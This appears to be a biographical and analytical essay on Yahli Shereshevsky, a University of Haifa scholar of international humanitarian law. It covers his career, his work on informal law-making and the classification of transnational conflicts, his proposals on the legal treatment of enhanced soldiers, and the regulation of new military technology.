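# Yahli Shereshevsky: scholar of the law of armed conflict and military technology

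## Education, academic posts and field of law

Yahli Shereshevsky is an international lawyer at the University of Haifa's Faculty of Law in Israel. His field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which regulates conduct in armed conflict. He writes about how states, courts and experts make and interpret its rules, and about what those rules require when armies adopt new technology.

Shereshevsky is probably best known in the debate on autonomous weapons for *Programmed to Obey*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*. He and Yuval Shany argued in it that a human should remain able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions, even if the weapon follows the law better than soldiers do. Shany, who holds a chair in international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had earlier supervised Shereshevsky's doctorate. Shereshevsky turned to weapons fairly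 late in his work. The University of Haifa lists eleven of his publications from 2015 to 2022, only two of them about military technology. The rest deal with law-making, treaty interpretation, the use of force and international criminal law.

### The law of armed conflict

Lawyers also call IHL the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Some of it is in treaties, which bind the states that join them. The core texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and separate treaties deal with particular weapons. The rest is customary international law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as legally required. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the first Additional Protocol, which has the fullest written rules on targeting, so arguments about what their forces may do often depend on custom. Custom has no official text,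 so lawyers have to infer it from what states do and how they justify it, which leaves plenty of room for dispute.

Much of the academic writing on autonomous weapons, as Shany and Shereshevsky note, is about whether a machine could accurately apply two rules on targeting. The principle of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, distinction permits an attack on an ammunition store beside a block of flats, but proportionality may still forbid it at an hour when the residents are at home, or with a bomb large enough to bring down their building. The law has no formula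 for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and whether a commander complied depends on what they could reasonably have expected beforehand, whatever the outcome.

IHL also binds both sides equally, whoever started the war and whoever has the better cause, a principle known as belligerent equality. A separate body of law governs whether a state may resort to force. The rule can look morally odd because it gives an aggressor's soldiers the same rights and duties as the soldiers defending against them. Shany and Shereshevsky defend it on practical grounds, arguing that if one side had stricter duties than the other, compliance would probably suffer, enforcement would become hopelessly political, and the war would cause more harm. They treat the rule as a leading example of IHL's pragmatic approach of setting aside questions of justice to reduce suffering. Shereshevsky's doctoral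 research already included this view of the law as a working compromise.

The compromise is easiest to picture in a war between two states with regular armies, but many recent wars have been different. In a transnational armed conflict, a state fights a non-state armed group across a border, as the United States did against al-Qaeda. The Geneva Conventions contain detailed rules for wars between states and far fewer for other conflicts, so states, courts and scholars have argued over which rules apply to transnational conflicts.

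An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The standard example in *Programmed to Obey* is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, identifies a target with its own software and fires a missile at it. People designed the drone and decided where to send it, but nobody approves the particular strike. The definition excludes drones whose pilots pick the target over a video link, as well as decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets while a human decides whether to attack.

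International law has no formal definition of an AWS, so states are negotiating without having agreed on what the category covers. The main forum is a Group of Governmental Experts, established in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Some of its members want a new treaty, while others, including the United States, have maintained that IHL already covers these weapons. In 2025, Shany and Shereshevsky thought the group was unlikely to agree on a treaty.

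### Jerusalem, Arusha and the doctorate

Shereshevsky received an LL.B. and a B.A. from the Hebrew University in 2009, both *summa cum laude*, according to an early biography from the University of Michigan Law School. The B.A. was in "Amirim", an interdisciplinary honours programme.

At the end of those studies he interned for several months in Arusha, Tanzania, at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, the United Nations court that tried leading figures in the 1994 genocide. In the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Interview with Yahli Shereshevsky*, undated but from his later time there, he calls the internship transformative and credits it with his interest in an academic career. The tribunal's legal questions fascinated him, but he recalls his discomfort when he visited Rwanda three months in and realized how detached his research had been from the killings. He says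 he went into scholarship hoping to study this kind of law without losing touch with events on the ground, and that he still often feels the pull of theory.

His first article on international criminal law, the law under which courts try individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, also grew out of Arusha. He doesn't name it in the interview, but it is very likely *Monetary Compensation as a Remedy for Fair Trial Violations under International Criminal Law* (2015), the earliest item on Haifa's list. It is about what an international court owes a defendant whose right to a fair trial it has violated. He returned to the field in 2020 with *The Unintended Negative Effect of Positive Complementarity*. The International Criminal Court may take a case only where national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, and positive complementarity is the policy of encouraging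 national courts to prosecute.

After Arusha he clerked for Eliezer Rivlin, Deputy Chief Justice of the Supreme Court of Israel, and then began a doctorate at the Hebrew University under Shany. During his doctorate he held the university's President's Scholarship for outstanding doctoral students, a place in the Hoffman Leadership and Responsibility Fellowship Program, a Kretzmer fellowship at the Minerva Center for Human Rights, and a Hans-Guth Dreyfus fellowship in conflict resolution and law. He also tutored students in public international law and coached the university's team for the Jean-Pictet competition, an international student contest in IHL.

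The dissertation's emphasis seems to have changed. The Michigan biography must date from about 2015, because it mentions the article on monetary compensation as recently published. At that point the dissertation was about the strain that contemporary asymmetrical conflicts put on the "pragmatic compromise ethos" of IHL. An asymmetrical conflict is one between very unequal opponents, typically a state's army and an armed group. Under such a compromise, each side accepts limits partly because it expects the other to do the same, and that expectation weakens when one side has an air force and the other fights from among civilians.

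The Hebrew University of Jerusalem records the finished dissertation as *International Humanitarian Law-Making and the Battle over the Law of Transnational Conflicts*. The title covers much the same wars as the early description, since a state fighting an armed group across a border is usually the far stronger party. But the early description was about pressure on existing rules, while the title introduces law-making and a contest over who decides what the rules are. His articles from those years have a similar focus. *Politics by Other Means* (2016) has "the battle over the law of transnational armed conflicts" in its subtitle, and *Back in the Game* (2019) is about law-making by states. The dissertation's title can't show how much of the original project survived, but he certainly kept the idea of IHL as a pragmatic compromise, because he and Shany examine it at length in *Programmed to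 Obey*.

The Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists 2019 as his year of graduation. On 29 October 2019, its International Law Forum opened a meeting by presenting him with the Malcolm and Judith Shaw Prize for an outstanding doctoral dissertation in public international law or human rights, according to the university's announcement, *International Law Forum Meeting* (2019).

### Michigan, two research centres and Haifa

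Shereshevsky's first research post abroad was as a Grotius Research Scholar at the University of Michigan Law School. He held it by the spring of 2017, when the programme of the school's *2017 Young Scholars' Conference* (2017) listed him as moderator of the international law panel on 1 April. David Hughes, then at Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada, was one of the panel's three speakers. In 2021 he and Shereshevsky published an article on emerging forms of legal argument about when states may use force.

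He then spent 2018–2019 as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Haifa's Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions. This centre is separate from the Minerva Center for Human Rights in Jerusalem, where he had held his doctoral fellowship. He next held a second postdoctoral fellowship at the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center.

Technology became one of Shereshevsky's main subjects at the Federmann centre. In the interview he traces this interest to *Back in the Game*, whose final section discusses the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding text in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The manual first interested him as an example of how states and non-state actors make law together, and it led him to cyber security and then to new technology generally.

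At the centre, Shereshevsky joined an existing project on how law should treat soldiers whose abilities technology has raised above the normal human range. Shany and Lubell had proposed the study in *Cyber-Human Enhancement*, and their plan included a postdoctoral researcher who would publish on the topic. Shereshevsky's article on enhanced soldiers came out of this project, as he explains in a blog post for the centre, *Enhanced Soldiers and Some General Thoughts on Technology in Warfare*. Shany therefore remained closely involved in his work after the doctorate. Shany also heads the CyberLaw programme at the university's cyber security centre, according to the Einstein Foundation's profile *Yuval Shany*.

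At this stage, Shereshevsky was drawn to military human enhancement rather than autonomous weapons. He told his interviewer that hardly anyone had studied enhancement, while autonomous weapons and cyber warfare already had plenty of scholarly attention. He was also interested in the close connection between human and machine that enhancement involves.

He next planned a project with the Hebrew University's school of computer science on cyber-attribution, which means establishing who is behind a cyberattack. He said that lawyers and computer scientists had been studying attribution separately, and that the project would bring them together to look at specific kinds of attack and work out which facts the law requires and which can be established technically. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center lists what is probably the same project as I-SCAPE. Haifa's publication list, which stops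 at 2022, has no article on attribution.

The University of Haifa's profiles list his posts in order but give no starting date for his faculty appointment. An older Hebrew profile has a photograph stored in a folder for October 2021, which suggests that he was there by about then. Since his Federmann fellowship came after one that ended in 2019, he most likely joined in 2020 or 2021.

Shereshevsky is a senior lecturer at the University of Haifa, but his rank is often confused because English sources also call him an associate professor. His Hebrew university profile gives his rank as *martze bakhir*, "senior lecturer". The English profile has "senior lecturer (associate professor)", and the author note to *Programmed to Obey* has "Associate Professor (Senior Lecturer)". All three refer to the same post. Israeli universities have four main ranks (lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor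 and full professor), so an Israeli associate professor ranks one step above him. The English version is presumably for North American readers, who might otherwise think a "lecturer" has a teaching-only job. The university's undated *Full-Time Faculty* list gives his title as "Dr.", while many of his colleagues are listed as "Prof."

Besides his faculty post, Shereshevsky is a principal investigator at Haifa's Minerva Center, where he was previously a postdoctoral fellow. He is also a member of the university's centre for law and technology.

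### Commentary on current events

Shereshevsky has also written for Just Security, an American online forum on law and national security, which lists him as a guest author with one article. The photograph beside it shows pictures of victims at the site of the music festival that Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, so the article presumably concerns that attack or the war that followed.

In 2019 he wrote a case note for the *American Journal of International Law* on *Yesh Din v. IDF Chief of General Staff*. Israeli human rights organisations had asked the Supreme Court to strike down the army's rules for opening fire during the 2018 protests at the Gaza border fence, and the court refused. The dispute was partly over whether soldiers were bound by the rules for armed conflict or by the stricter rules for police officers facing a crowd.

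## How the rules of war are made and interpreted

States wrote most of modern IHL as treaties, but they have largely stopped making new ones. Since the Additional Protocols of 1977, they have agreed only on narrow subjects such as landmines and cluster munitions. Many wars are now fought between a state and an armed group, and the two sides want very different rules. Shereshevsky (2019) explains in *Back in the Game* that almost everyone in the field thinks a new treaty for such wars is practically impossible. Arguments about the law have therefore moved into other kinds of text.

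Shereshevsky studies this shift as informal law-making. He uses the term broadly to mean writing non-binding texts, such as manuals, declarations and official reports, that are intended to shape international law. These texts can matter because many binding rules on war are vague, and somebody has to fill in the detail before a commander or a judge can apply them.

### How a non-binding text gains influence

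The treaties protect civilians from attack unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a farmer who picks up a rifle for an afternoon, but much harder to apply to a member of an armed group who is asleep at home or who only keeps the group's accounts. The question of when such members may be attacked became urgent in the early 2000s, when the United States and Israel adopted policies of targeted killing.

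The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that lawyers often call the guardian of IHL, began work on an answer with a group of experts in 2003. Its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* introduced the "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the fighting. In the ICRC's view, a state may target a group's members at any time only if they have this function. The experts could not agree. According to W. Hays Parks, a critic of the project, at least a third of them asked the ICRC to remove their names from the document, and the ICRC published it alone. The guidance still became the main reference point. The treaty's wording hadn't changed, but lawyers who thought membership of a group was enough to make someone a target now had to explain why they rejected the ICRC's test.

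Shereshevsky concludes that texts with no legal authority can be influential partly because they are available and there is nothing comparable to use instead. He imagines a law clerk at the International Court of Justice who has to find out whether an article of the first Additional Protocol is also customary law. She could research the practice of states herself, which would take a very long time, or she could open the ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL. If she has no strong view, the study is the sensible place to start. Other people in her position will do the same, and the study becomes the common reference.

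This would explain why attacks on the ICRC study did it so little harm. The Bush administration published a twenty-page response, mostly about the study's method, but offered no rival account of the rules, so anyone who needed to know what the rules were still had only the study to consult.

Shereshevsky also draws on Steven Ratner's research on a European official who used non-binding norms to help prevent ethnic conflict. Ratner found that these norms worked especially well on people who knew little international law, while a small group of foreign ministry specialists insisted on the difference between binding and non-binding rules. This could be a problem for Shereshevsky's argument, since the people who argue about IHL are mostly lawyers. He answers that lawyers now specialise so narrowly that even experts are often outsiders to the question they are considering. I find this plausible,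 but his case rests on examples and reasoning about incentives, without a systematic count of how often courts or governments relied on such texts.

### The contest over transnational armed conflicts

Lawyers can also change the law by reclassifying a war. In *Politics by Other Means: The Battle over the Classification of Asymmetrical Conflicts*, Shereshevsky (2016) examined how they did so with transnational armed conflicts.

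Lawyers call wars between states international armed conflicts. Treaties contain fewer rules for non-international ones because states wanted fewer. In 1949 the ICRC proposed applying all the rules to every armed conflict, but many governments refused. They accepted only Common Article 3, a short list of minimum protections that appears in all four Geneva Conventions. A second attempt in the 1970s led to a separate protocol, which was still limited.

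The largest remaining gap concerns combatant immunity. A soldier in a war between states commits no crime by killing an enemy soldier in a lawful attack, but a government can try a rebel for murder for the same act. The rebel has little legal incentive to spare civilians, because he faces prosecution even if he attacks only soldiers.

For decades, humanitarian organisations, judges and scholars tried to close the gap by bringing more conflicts under the fuller rules. Shereshevsky calls this the inclusive approach. His main example is the *Tadić* case at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of a foreign state. The trial chamber required "effective control" by the Yugoslav army and did not find it. In 1999 the appeals chamber required only "overall control", found it, and classified the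 conflict as international.

After 2001, most of the same people took the opposite position on the American war against al-Qaeda and said it was not international. Shereshevsky calls this the exclusive approach because it keeps most of international humanitarian law from applying to the conflict.

The treaties did not require that choice. Bohrer, Dill and Duffy say transnational conflicts are hard to classify, like Goofy, who can't easily be called a dog because he drives a car and wears a hat. Common Article 2 covers conflicts between two or more states that have joined the Geneva Conventions, and al-Qaeda is not a state. Common Article 3 covers conflicts "not of an international character" in the territory of one of those states, which on a plain reading means a civil war. The Bush administration concluded that neither article applied. To avoid this gap in the law, humanitarian lawyers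 read Article 2 strictly but read Article 3 loosely enough to cover transnational conflicts in the territory of any state that has joined the Conventions.

They could have interpreted Article 2 more broadly instead. Israel's Supreme Court had treated any armed conflict that crosses a state's borders as international. The scholar Dapo Akande reached a similar result by arguing that a state that attacks an armed group on another state's territory without that state's consent is also using force against that state.

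Shereshevsky attributes this to the rise of international human rights law, which protects individuals against the power of states and is generally stricter than IHL about killing and detention. IHL has few rules for non-international conflicts, and human rights law can fill the gaps. Two cases about British detention show how classifying a conflict as international or non-international may affect the outcome. In *Hassan* (2014), which arose from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the right to liberty in light of IHL and found no violation. In *Serdar Mohammed*, which arose from the non-international conflict in Afghanistan, the English courts held that IHL gave no power to detain and found that Britain had violated the same right. The UK Supreme Court ruled on that case in 2017.

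David Luban and others had described the politics of IHL as a contest between military and humanitarian lawyers. Shereshevsky describes three camps. One wants as little regulation of war as possible, another wants IHL to apply as fully as possible, and the third wants war to be regulated mainly by human rights law. He is wary of the third camp's strategy even on humanitarian grounds. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the US Supreme Court applied Common Article 3 to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Many humanitarian lawyers saw this as a victory, but he thinks it may have been a Pyrrhic one. The United States was reluctant to apply human rights law to its conduct abroad, so detainees might get Common Article 3's minimal rules without the human rights law that was supposed to supplement them.

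Shereshevsky infers the motive mainly from the contrast between Yugoslavia and the later conflicts. The contrast is suggestive, but the cases differ, and he concedes that the Yugoslav war looked more like a war between states. He also accepts that lawyers may not have consciously chosen their readings for political reasons. The humanitarian lawyer Marco Sassòli defended the non-international label more simply, arguing that some law had to apply. Shereshevsky replies that the international label would also have filled the gap, and with more law. He seems to me right about the available readings, but his reply can't establish why any particular lawyer preferred one of them.

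### Why states returned

In the early 2000s the United States and Israel said little about the law of these conflicts unless a court or an international body made them. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, two scholars close to the military, complained about this silence in 2015, but Shereshevsky argues that it was already ending. Both governments had assumed that their conduct would shape the law whatever anyone else wrote. They then saw other people's texts become the standard account and began to write their own.

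He expects a state to do this when five conditions hold together:

- Non-state actors have produced texts on the issue, or soon will.
- The state has a significant interest in it.
- The state disagrees with what those texts contain.
- No influential non-state text already puts the state's side.
- A treaty or a joint declaration would cost too much to negotiate.

The last condition extends an argument that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made about soft law, a loose term for norms that are not fully binding. They argued that states may choose soft law over a treaty because it is easier to agree on. A government can produce a text even more easily when it writes alone.

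The new state texts closely resemble the ICRC's. The US Department of Defense published a *Law of War Manual* of about 1,200 pages in 2015, with almost 7,000 footnotes. The footnotes are there to persuade other lawyers, since a short list of rules would have been enough to state the American position. The department put the manual online, with an email address in it for comments, and its drafters defended it at conferences. After heavy criticism, including of a section on journalists, the department revised it twice in 2016. According to the preface, the manual doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government, but Shereshevsky expects lawyers to consult it as the American position anyway, since they have little else to consult.

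### Israel's report on the 2014 Gaza conflict

Israel's report on the 2014 war in Gaza shows the method more fully. The war killed 2,251 Palestinians, including 1,462 civilians, according to the inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council. Israel's interim count was 2,125. It identified 761 of them as civilians and 936 as militants, and listed the other 428, men and boys aged 16 to 50, separately. A large group of international lawyers condemned the offensive, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court opened a preliminary examination. Israel refused to cooperate with the Council's inquiry and prepared its own report.

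Israel first gave two outsiders access to its military lawyers. Schmitt and John Merriam, an American military lawyer, spoke with them at length about their views on targeting. Schmitt and Merriam published articles shortly before the official report came out. They discussed Israel's legal positions favourably and stressed their own independence. Shereshevsky thinks Israeli officials probably expected the articles to strengthen the report's authority.

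Israel published the report in 2015, only in English, which suggests that it was writing mainly for readers abroad. Only about twenty of the 164 pages in its report after the 2009 war covered the law. The 2015 report had more detailed legal analysis, including on the use of artillery in towns, and explicitly rejected the ICRC's continuous combat function test. Lawyers could now compare the ICRC's position on whether a state may target someone solely for belonging to an armed group with a government's reasoned answer.

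Israel was more cautious about classification and did not commit to calling such conflicts international or non-international. It cited its own Supreme Court's ruling that they are international alongside academic writing, even though the ruling was a binding precedent. Shereshevsky suggests this may be because the non-international label would expose Israelis to fewer charges. When he wrote, the International Criminal Court's statute listed nineteen war crimes for non-international conflicts and thirty-four for international ones.

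Israel kept promoting its positions after the war. Its military lawyers held an international conference in 2015 with more than seventy participants and a larger one in 2017. Participants met field commanders and toured the border areas. The *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* published papers from the 2017 conference.

All this is good evidence that Israel was trying to influence the law, but weaker evidence for the five conditions, because Shereshevsky developed them from the same two countries he uses to illustrate them. He also acknowledges other possible causes, including domestic pressure for transparency in the United States and the greater intensity of the later wars in Gaza. He leaves open whether the state texts would succeed, and notes that the first Trump administration was already less engaged with international law than its predecessor.

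A state has less reason to write its own text on the law if a non-state text already suits it. Shereshevsky thinks this happened with the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, which Schmitt led. On armed groups, for example, the manual first presents the view that membership is enough to make someone a target, and then the ICRC's view. Neither the United States nor Israel had written much about IHL in cyberspace by 2019. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied eleven cyber incidents and found that state practice gave only limited support to some key Tallinn rules. Shereshevsky replied that the states involved hadn't criticized the rules either. But states keep quiet about cyber operations for many reasons, including secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence for either side.

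### Law-making in domestic courts

National courts also shape IHL, and Shereshevsky writes about them in *Targeting the Targeted Killings Case* (2018). In the Targeted Killings case, two human rights organisations asked Israel's Supreme Court to review the army's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. The court's 2006 judgment was the leading text on the subject until the ICRC published its guidance three years later. The judgment is binding in Israel, but lawyers in other countries are free to ignore it, so its influence there depends on whether it persuades them, much as a manual's does.

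Shereshevsky treats national courts as both domestic and international actors. When a government won't explain its legal position, a lawsuit can force it to, and the judgment may fill the gap. Outside lawyers can also influence the result. In *Hamdan*, humanitarian and human rights lawyers filed many briefs, and the scholar Marko Milanovic noticed that the judgment repeated a citation error from one of those briefs. In *Serdar Mohammed*, the English Court of Appeal referred to academic blog posts over the government's objection.

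The 2018 article also discusses the Israeli court's growing reluctance to review how the army fights. The court had stopped translating its national security judgments into English, which Shereshevsky took as a sign of Israel's declining role as an international actor. Foreign lawyers are unlikely to rely on judgments they can't read. The government, by contrast, chose to publish its Gaza reports in English. He mentions a power struggle between the government and the court as another possible explanation for those reports.

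### Preparatory work and treaty interpretation

One way to interpret Common Article 3 is to look up what its drafters said. Lawyers call the record of a treaty's drafting its preparatory work, or *travaux préparatoires*. It includes earlier drafts, proposals and the minutes of negotiations.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, gives a treaty's preparatory work a secondary place in interpretation. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the words in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of later agreements and practice between the parties. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use preparatory work to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, but to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads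 to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Shereshevsky thought Common Article 3 ambiguous enough to justify looking at the drafting record. In 1949 the American delegate, Leland Harrison, spoke of conflicts "within the territory of a state party" and of a government's right to put down rebellion. Other delegates made similar points, which suggests that they had civil wars in mind. But the purpose of the Conventions is to protect people in war, which favours a wider reading. He concluded that the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation couldn't easily settle the dispute, because text and purpose may support different readings and the interpreter still has to choose between them.

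The Vienna rules can also require a judge who has read a treaty's drafting record, and decided that the treaty was clear without it, to keep the record from affecting the result. Tom Noah and Shereshevsky studied this problem in *Does Exposure to Preparatory Work Affect Treaty Interpretation?* (2017), an experimental study of international law students and experts in the *European Journal of International Law*. If exposure sways interpreters even when the rules require them to disregard the record, Article 32 restrains them less than it appears to. Including experts matters because they advise governments and argue treaty cases, and their experience might make them better than students at setting the record aside.

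*Explaining the Practical Purchase of Soft Law* (2021), a chapter by Shereshevsky and Tomer Broude, also draws on psychology. It offers "competing and complementary behavioral hypotheses" for the influence of soft law. One is status quo bias. If lawyers come to see a non-binding text as the existing law, they may stick with it simply because it is there. Another is social influence. People may follow a text because they assume that respected colleagues know better, or because they don't want to stand out. Broude and Shereshevsky also distinguish between types of soft law. An expert can discount an explicitly non-binding declaration more easily than a study presented as a restatement of binding law.

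Shereshevsky had already used these ideas in *Back in the Game*, which drew on the then-unpublished chapter. There he added anchoring, the tendency of a first reference point to pull later judgments towards it. He offered all of these ideas as possible explanations without testing any, and argued that a text's visibility mattered whichever applied.

Sassòli (2022) cited *Back in the Game* in *How will international humanitarian law develop in the future?*. He proposed that states agree on core obligations and principles, and that each state and armed group then work out the details internally but publish them. His plan would keep a role for texts that one party writes alone, but tie them to the principles states had agreed on. It would also include armed groups, which Shereshevsky had left out of *Back in the Game* because they had led very few significant law-making efforts.

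## Enhanced soldiers and the regulation of new military technology

Shereshevsky kept much the same concern when he moved from studying wars against armed groups to new military technology. In both fields the treaties are old and new ones are unlikely, so lawyers argue over how far the existing rules apply. He also saw that in both, scholars and other non-state actors usually interpret the law first, and states join in later, if at all.

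In 2021, Shereshevsky wrote in *Are All Soldiers Created Equal?* that states had not yet addressed how the law applies to enhanced soldiers, and that scholars had a chance to shape the rules while the technology was still emerging. The article is itself a small example of informal law-making, as he broadly defines it.

### Equal rules for unequal soldiers

The article opens with the 1899 Hague Peace Conference's ban on expanding bullets, which widen inside the body and leave worse wounds. Britain was one of two countries to oppose the ban. Its military adviser, Sir John Ardagh, argued that a "civilized" soldier withdraws once he is hit, while a "savage" keeps charging, so colonial wars needed a more damaging bullet. Arthur Raffalovich replied that both were men and deserved the same treatment. Shereshevsky expected armies to revive Ardagh's reasoning and argue that enhanced soldiers can be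 treated more harshly because they are tougher.

Shereshevsky borrows his definition from Patrick Lin and colleagues. An enhanced soldier is one who has undergone a procedure meant to raise their abilities, not just to maintain or restore their health. Contact lenses don't count because they only restore normal sight, but an implant that lets a soldier see infrared light does. Coffee and ordinary training are harder to classify, though he thinks little in his argument depends on them.

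Shereshevsky sorts enhancements into three kinds. Biochemical enhancements are drugs, which armies have long used. Both sides in the Second World War gave soldiers amphetamine-type stimulants, and several armed forces have reportedly approved modafinil, which keeps sleep-deprived soldiers near their normal performance. Cybernetic enhancements link the brain to a machine, for example to let a soldier control a drone directly. Prosthetic enhancements improve the body, as the infrared implant would. He limits his argument to fairly modest changes in the near future and says armies made up mostly of "super soldiers" would require fresh thinking.

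Belligerent equality means that the same rules apply to both sides in a war, so it doesn't directly answer the new form of Ardagh's argument, which is about different soldiers in the same army. To address that argument, Shereshevsky uses equality law's distinction between formal equality, which treats everyone alike, and substantive equality, which takes account of relevant differences, usually to help people who are worse off. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, already provides for some substantive equality. It requires separate dormitories for women and care for prisoners with special medical needs, and it allows privileged treatment on grounds such as health and age.

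He proposes a one-directional approach, in which personal differences may add protection but never reduce it. A captured soldier whose implant needs constant maintenance could be entitled to special care, or perhaps to early release if the camp can't provide it. A captured soldier with an unusual tolerance for pain would have the same protection from rough interrogation as everyone else.

### The prisoner who needs little sleep

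The hardest case in the article is sleep deprivation, which international bodies widely regard as at least inhuman and degrading treatment. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, who wrote an early study of enhanced soldiers, suggested that this might not hold for a prisoner whose enhancement lets him stay awake for long periods without serious harm. Some case law supports their suggestion. The European Court of Human Rights judges the severity of ill-treatment by all the circumstances, including in some cases the victim's age, sex and health. If a victim's vulnerability is relevant, it seems only consistent to consider a soldier's enhanced resilience too.

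Shereshevsky concedes that this is a strong argument. He first replies that courts have used personal circumstances almost exclusively to widen the prohibition. In *Soering* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights considered a man's age and mental state when it ruled against extraditing him to face the death penalty. Shereshevsky describes the case law fairly, but the reason may only be that governments have rarely argued that a victim was too resilient to suffer.

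His main reply is about what would happen if the law allowed the exception. He adapts it from the debate over the "ticking bomb", the imagined case in which only torture will reveal a bomb's location in time. Oren Gross had defended an absolute legal ban even for people who think torture could be right in that situation. Three of the arguments carry over:

- Interrogators would make mistakes. They may not know whether a prisoner is enhanced, in what way or how strongly, and measuring his resistance to pain could itself require illegal medical tests.
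- The exception would send a message. Anyone who saw a silent video of a police officer beating a person who feels little pain would take it for ordinary brutality. Separate rules would also mark enhanced soldiers as a different kind of human being, which could encourage cruelty towards them.
- The practice would spread. An interrogator who may keep an enhanced prisoner awake can soon say the same of an ordinary prisoner who seems hardy.

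He argues that abuse could realistically spread from one kind of prisoner to another because people are rarely held accountable for abuse in secret interrogations. In Israel, more than 1,200 complaints about the security service since 2001 had produced no indictment by 2019. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence closed many hundreds of investigations into the treatment of detainees in Iraq because it judged the alleged abuse not severe enough. These figures are better evidence of weak accountability than of abuse spreading between kinds of prisoners. The argument from mistakes is stronger because it doesn't require predicting how society will react to enhancement.

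Shereshevsky would still allow extra protection for vulnerable prisoners, even if officials can measure vulnerability no better than resilience. He argues that states badly want information from prisoners, so they could abuse a rule that allows harsher treatment but not one that only adds restrictions. He accepts that equal treatment has drawbacks, including lost intelligence and a weaker disincentive to enhance soldiers. He thinks an exception allowing harsher treatment would do more harm in most cases, but that a dramatic change in the technology could alter the balance.

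### Blinding lasers and the value of a target

The strongest treaty support for the opposing view is a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with corrective devices. Dinniss and Kleffner concluded that the ban probably doesn't protect soldiers with enhanced vision.

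Shereshevsky reads the protocol the opposite way, concluding that it also bans a laser that by design will inevitably blind visually enhanced soldiers. His method resembles that of his earlier work on treaty interpretation. The protocol's purpose is to spare people lifelong blindness. The negotiators added "unenhanced" to allow lasers aimed at optical equipment, and he found no sign that anyone had considered soldiers whose improved sight is part of their body. Louise Doswald-Beck, who led the ICRC's campaign for the ban, had argued that even aiming a laser at binoculars is deliberate blinding, because the beam passes straight through to the eye.

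This argument relies heavily on the rule's purpose. The fact that the drafters overlooked a case doesn't show how they would have decided it. The wording may support him more than he acknowledges, since an eye improved by a drug is still a naked eye, although that is harder to say of an eye with an electronic implant.

His argument about weapons in general is more practical. IHL forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and Dinniss and Kleffner thought that a weapon designed for use against enhanced soldiers might be lawful even if using it on others would not be. Shereshevsky replies that enhanced soldiers have no duty to identify themselves, so such a weapon would hit ordinary soldiers too. Many enhanced soldiers would also feel pain normally, because their enhancement is to their eyesight or hearing.

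Shereshevsky leaves open whether an enhanced soldier should count as a more valuable target than an ordinary one. Under the principle of proportionality, a more valuable target can justify more incidental harm to civilians, and lawyers generally accept this for senior commanders. Extending the idea down the ranks would mean comparing the value of a sniper, a scout and a sergeant. He leans towards giving all these soldiers similar value, with a possible exception for separate enhanced units that bring a significant military advantage.

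His reason comes partly from the wars he had studied before. After the 2014 Gaza conflict, Schmitt and Merriam argued that Israeli society's acute fear of casualties and of soldiers being captured could legitimately count in the proportionality calculation. Shereshevsky thought the strong criticism of this argument was justified, because the argument lets a state loosen its obligations by appealing to its own culture. He has the same worry about letting attackers estimate the worth of each enhanced soldier, since a generous estimate would permit more harm to civilians.

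### Why treaties are unlikely

Shereshevsky did not expect a new treaty, although one could settle many of these disputes. He explained why in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* (2022), an article in the ICRC's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Besides human enhancement, the article also covers cyber operations, drones and military artificial intelligence.

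States have very unequal access to military technology, so they want different rules. A government with advanced autonomous drones would lose an advantage by accepting tight limits, while a government without them would lose little and gain some safety. A treaty that satisfies governments without these drones probably won't attract those that have them. There is a similar divide between states and armed groups.

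Weapons treaties are a partial exception. States have continued to ban particular weapons: blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel mines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Shereshevsky cites a critical history by Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand, who suggest that states have often banned weapons because they were of limited military use. He also cites Sean Watts on the crossbow, which medieval authorities tried to ban but armies kept because it worked. If that pattern holds, states are least likely to ban the technologies that their armies value most.

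Because treaties are unattainable, states and others turn to informal law-making, much as they did with armed groups. *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies* identifies two difficulties that make even informal law-making harder for technology.

First, nobody knows how armies will end up using a new military technology, so governments are less sure what rules would suit them. The leading military power may not gain the most from loose rules on cyber operations, for example, because a force that depends on networks is exposed to attacks on them. Jacquelyn Schneider, whom Shereshevsky cites, calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. Such uncertainty could in theory help negotiators, since governments that don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them may agree to a fair one, but it also gives them a reason to wait.

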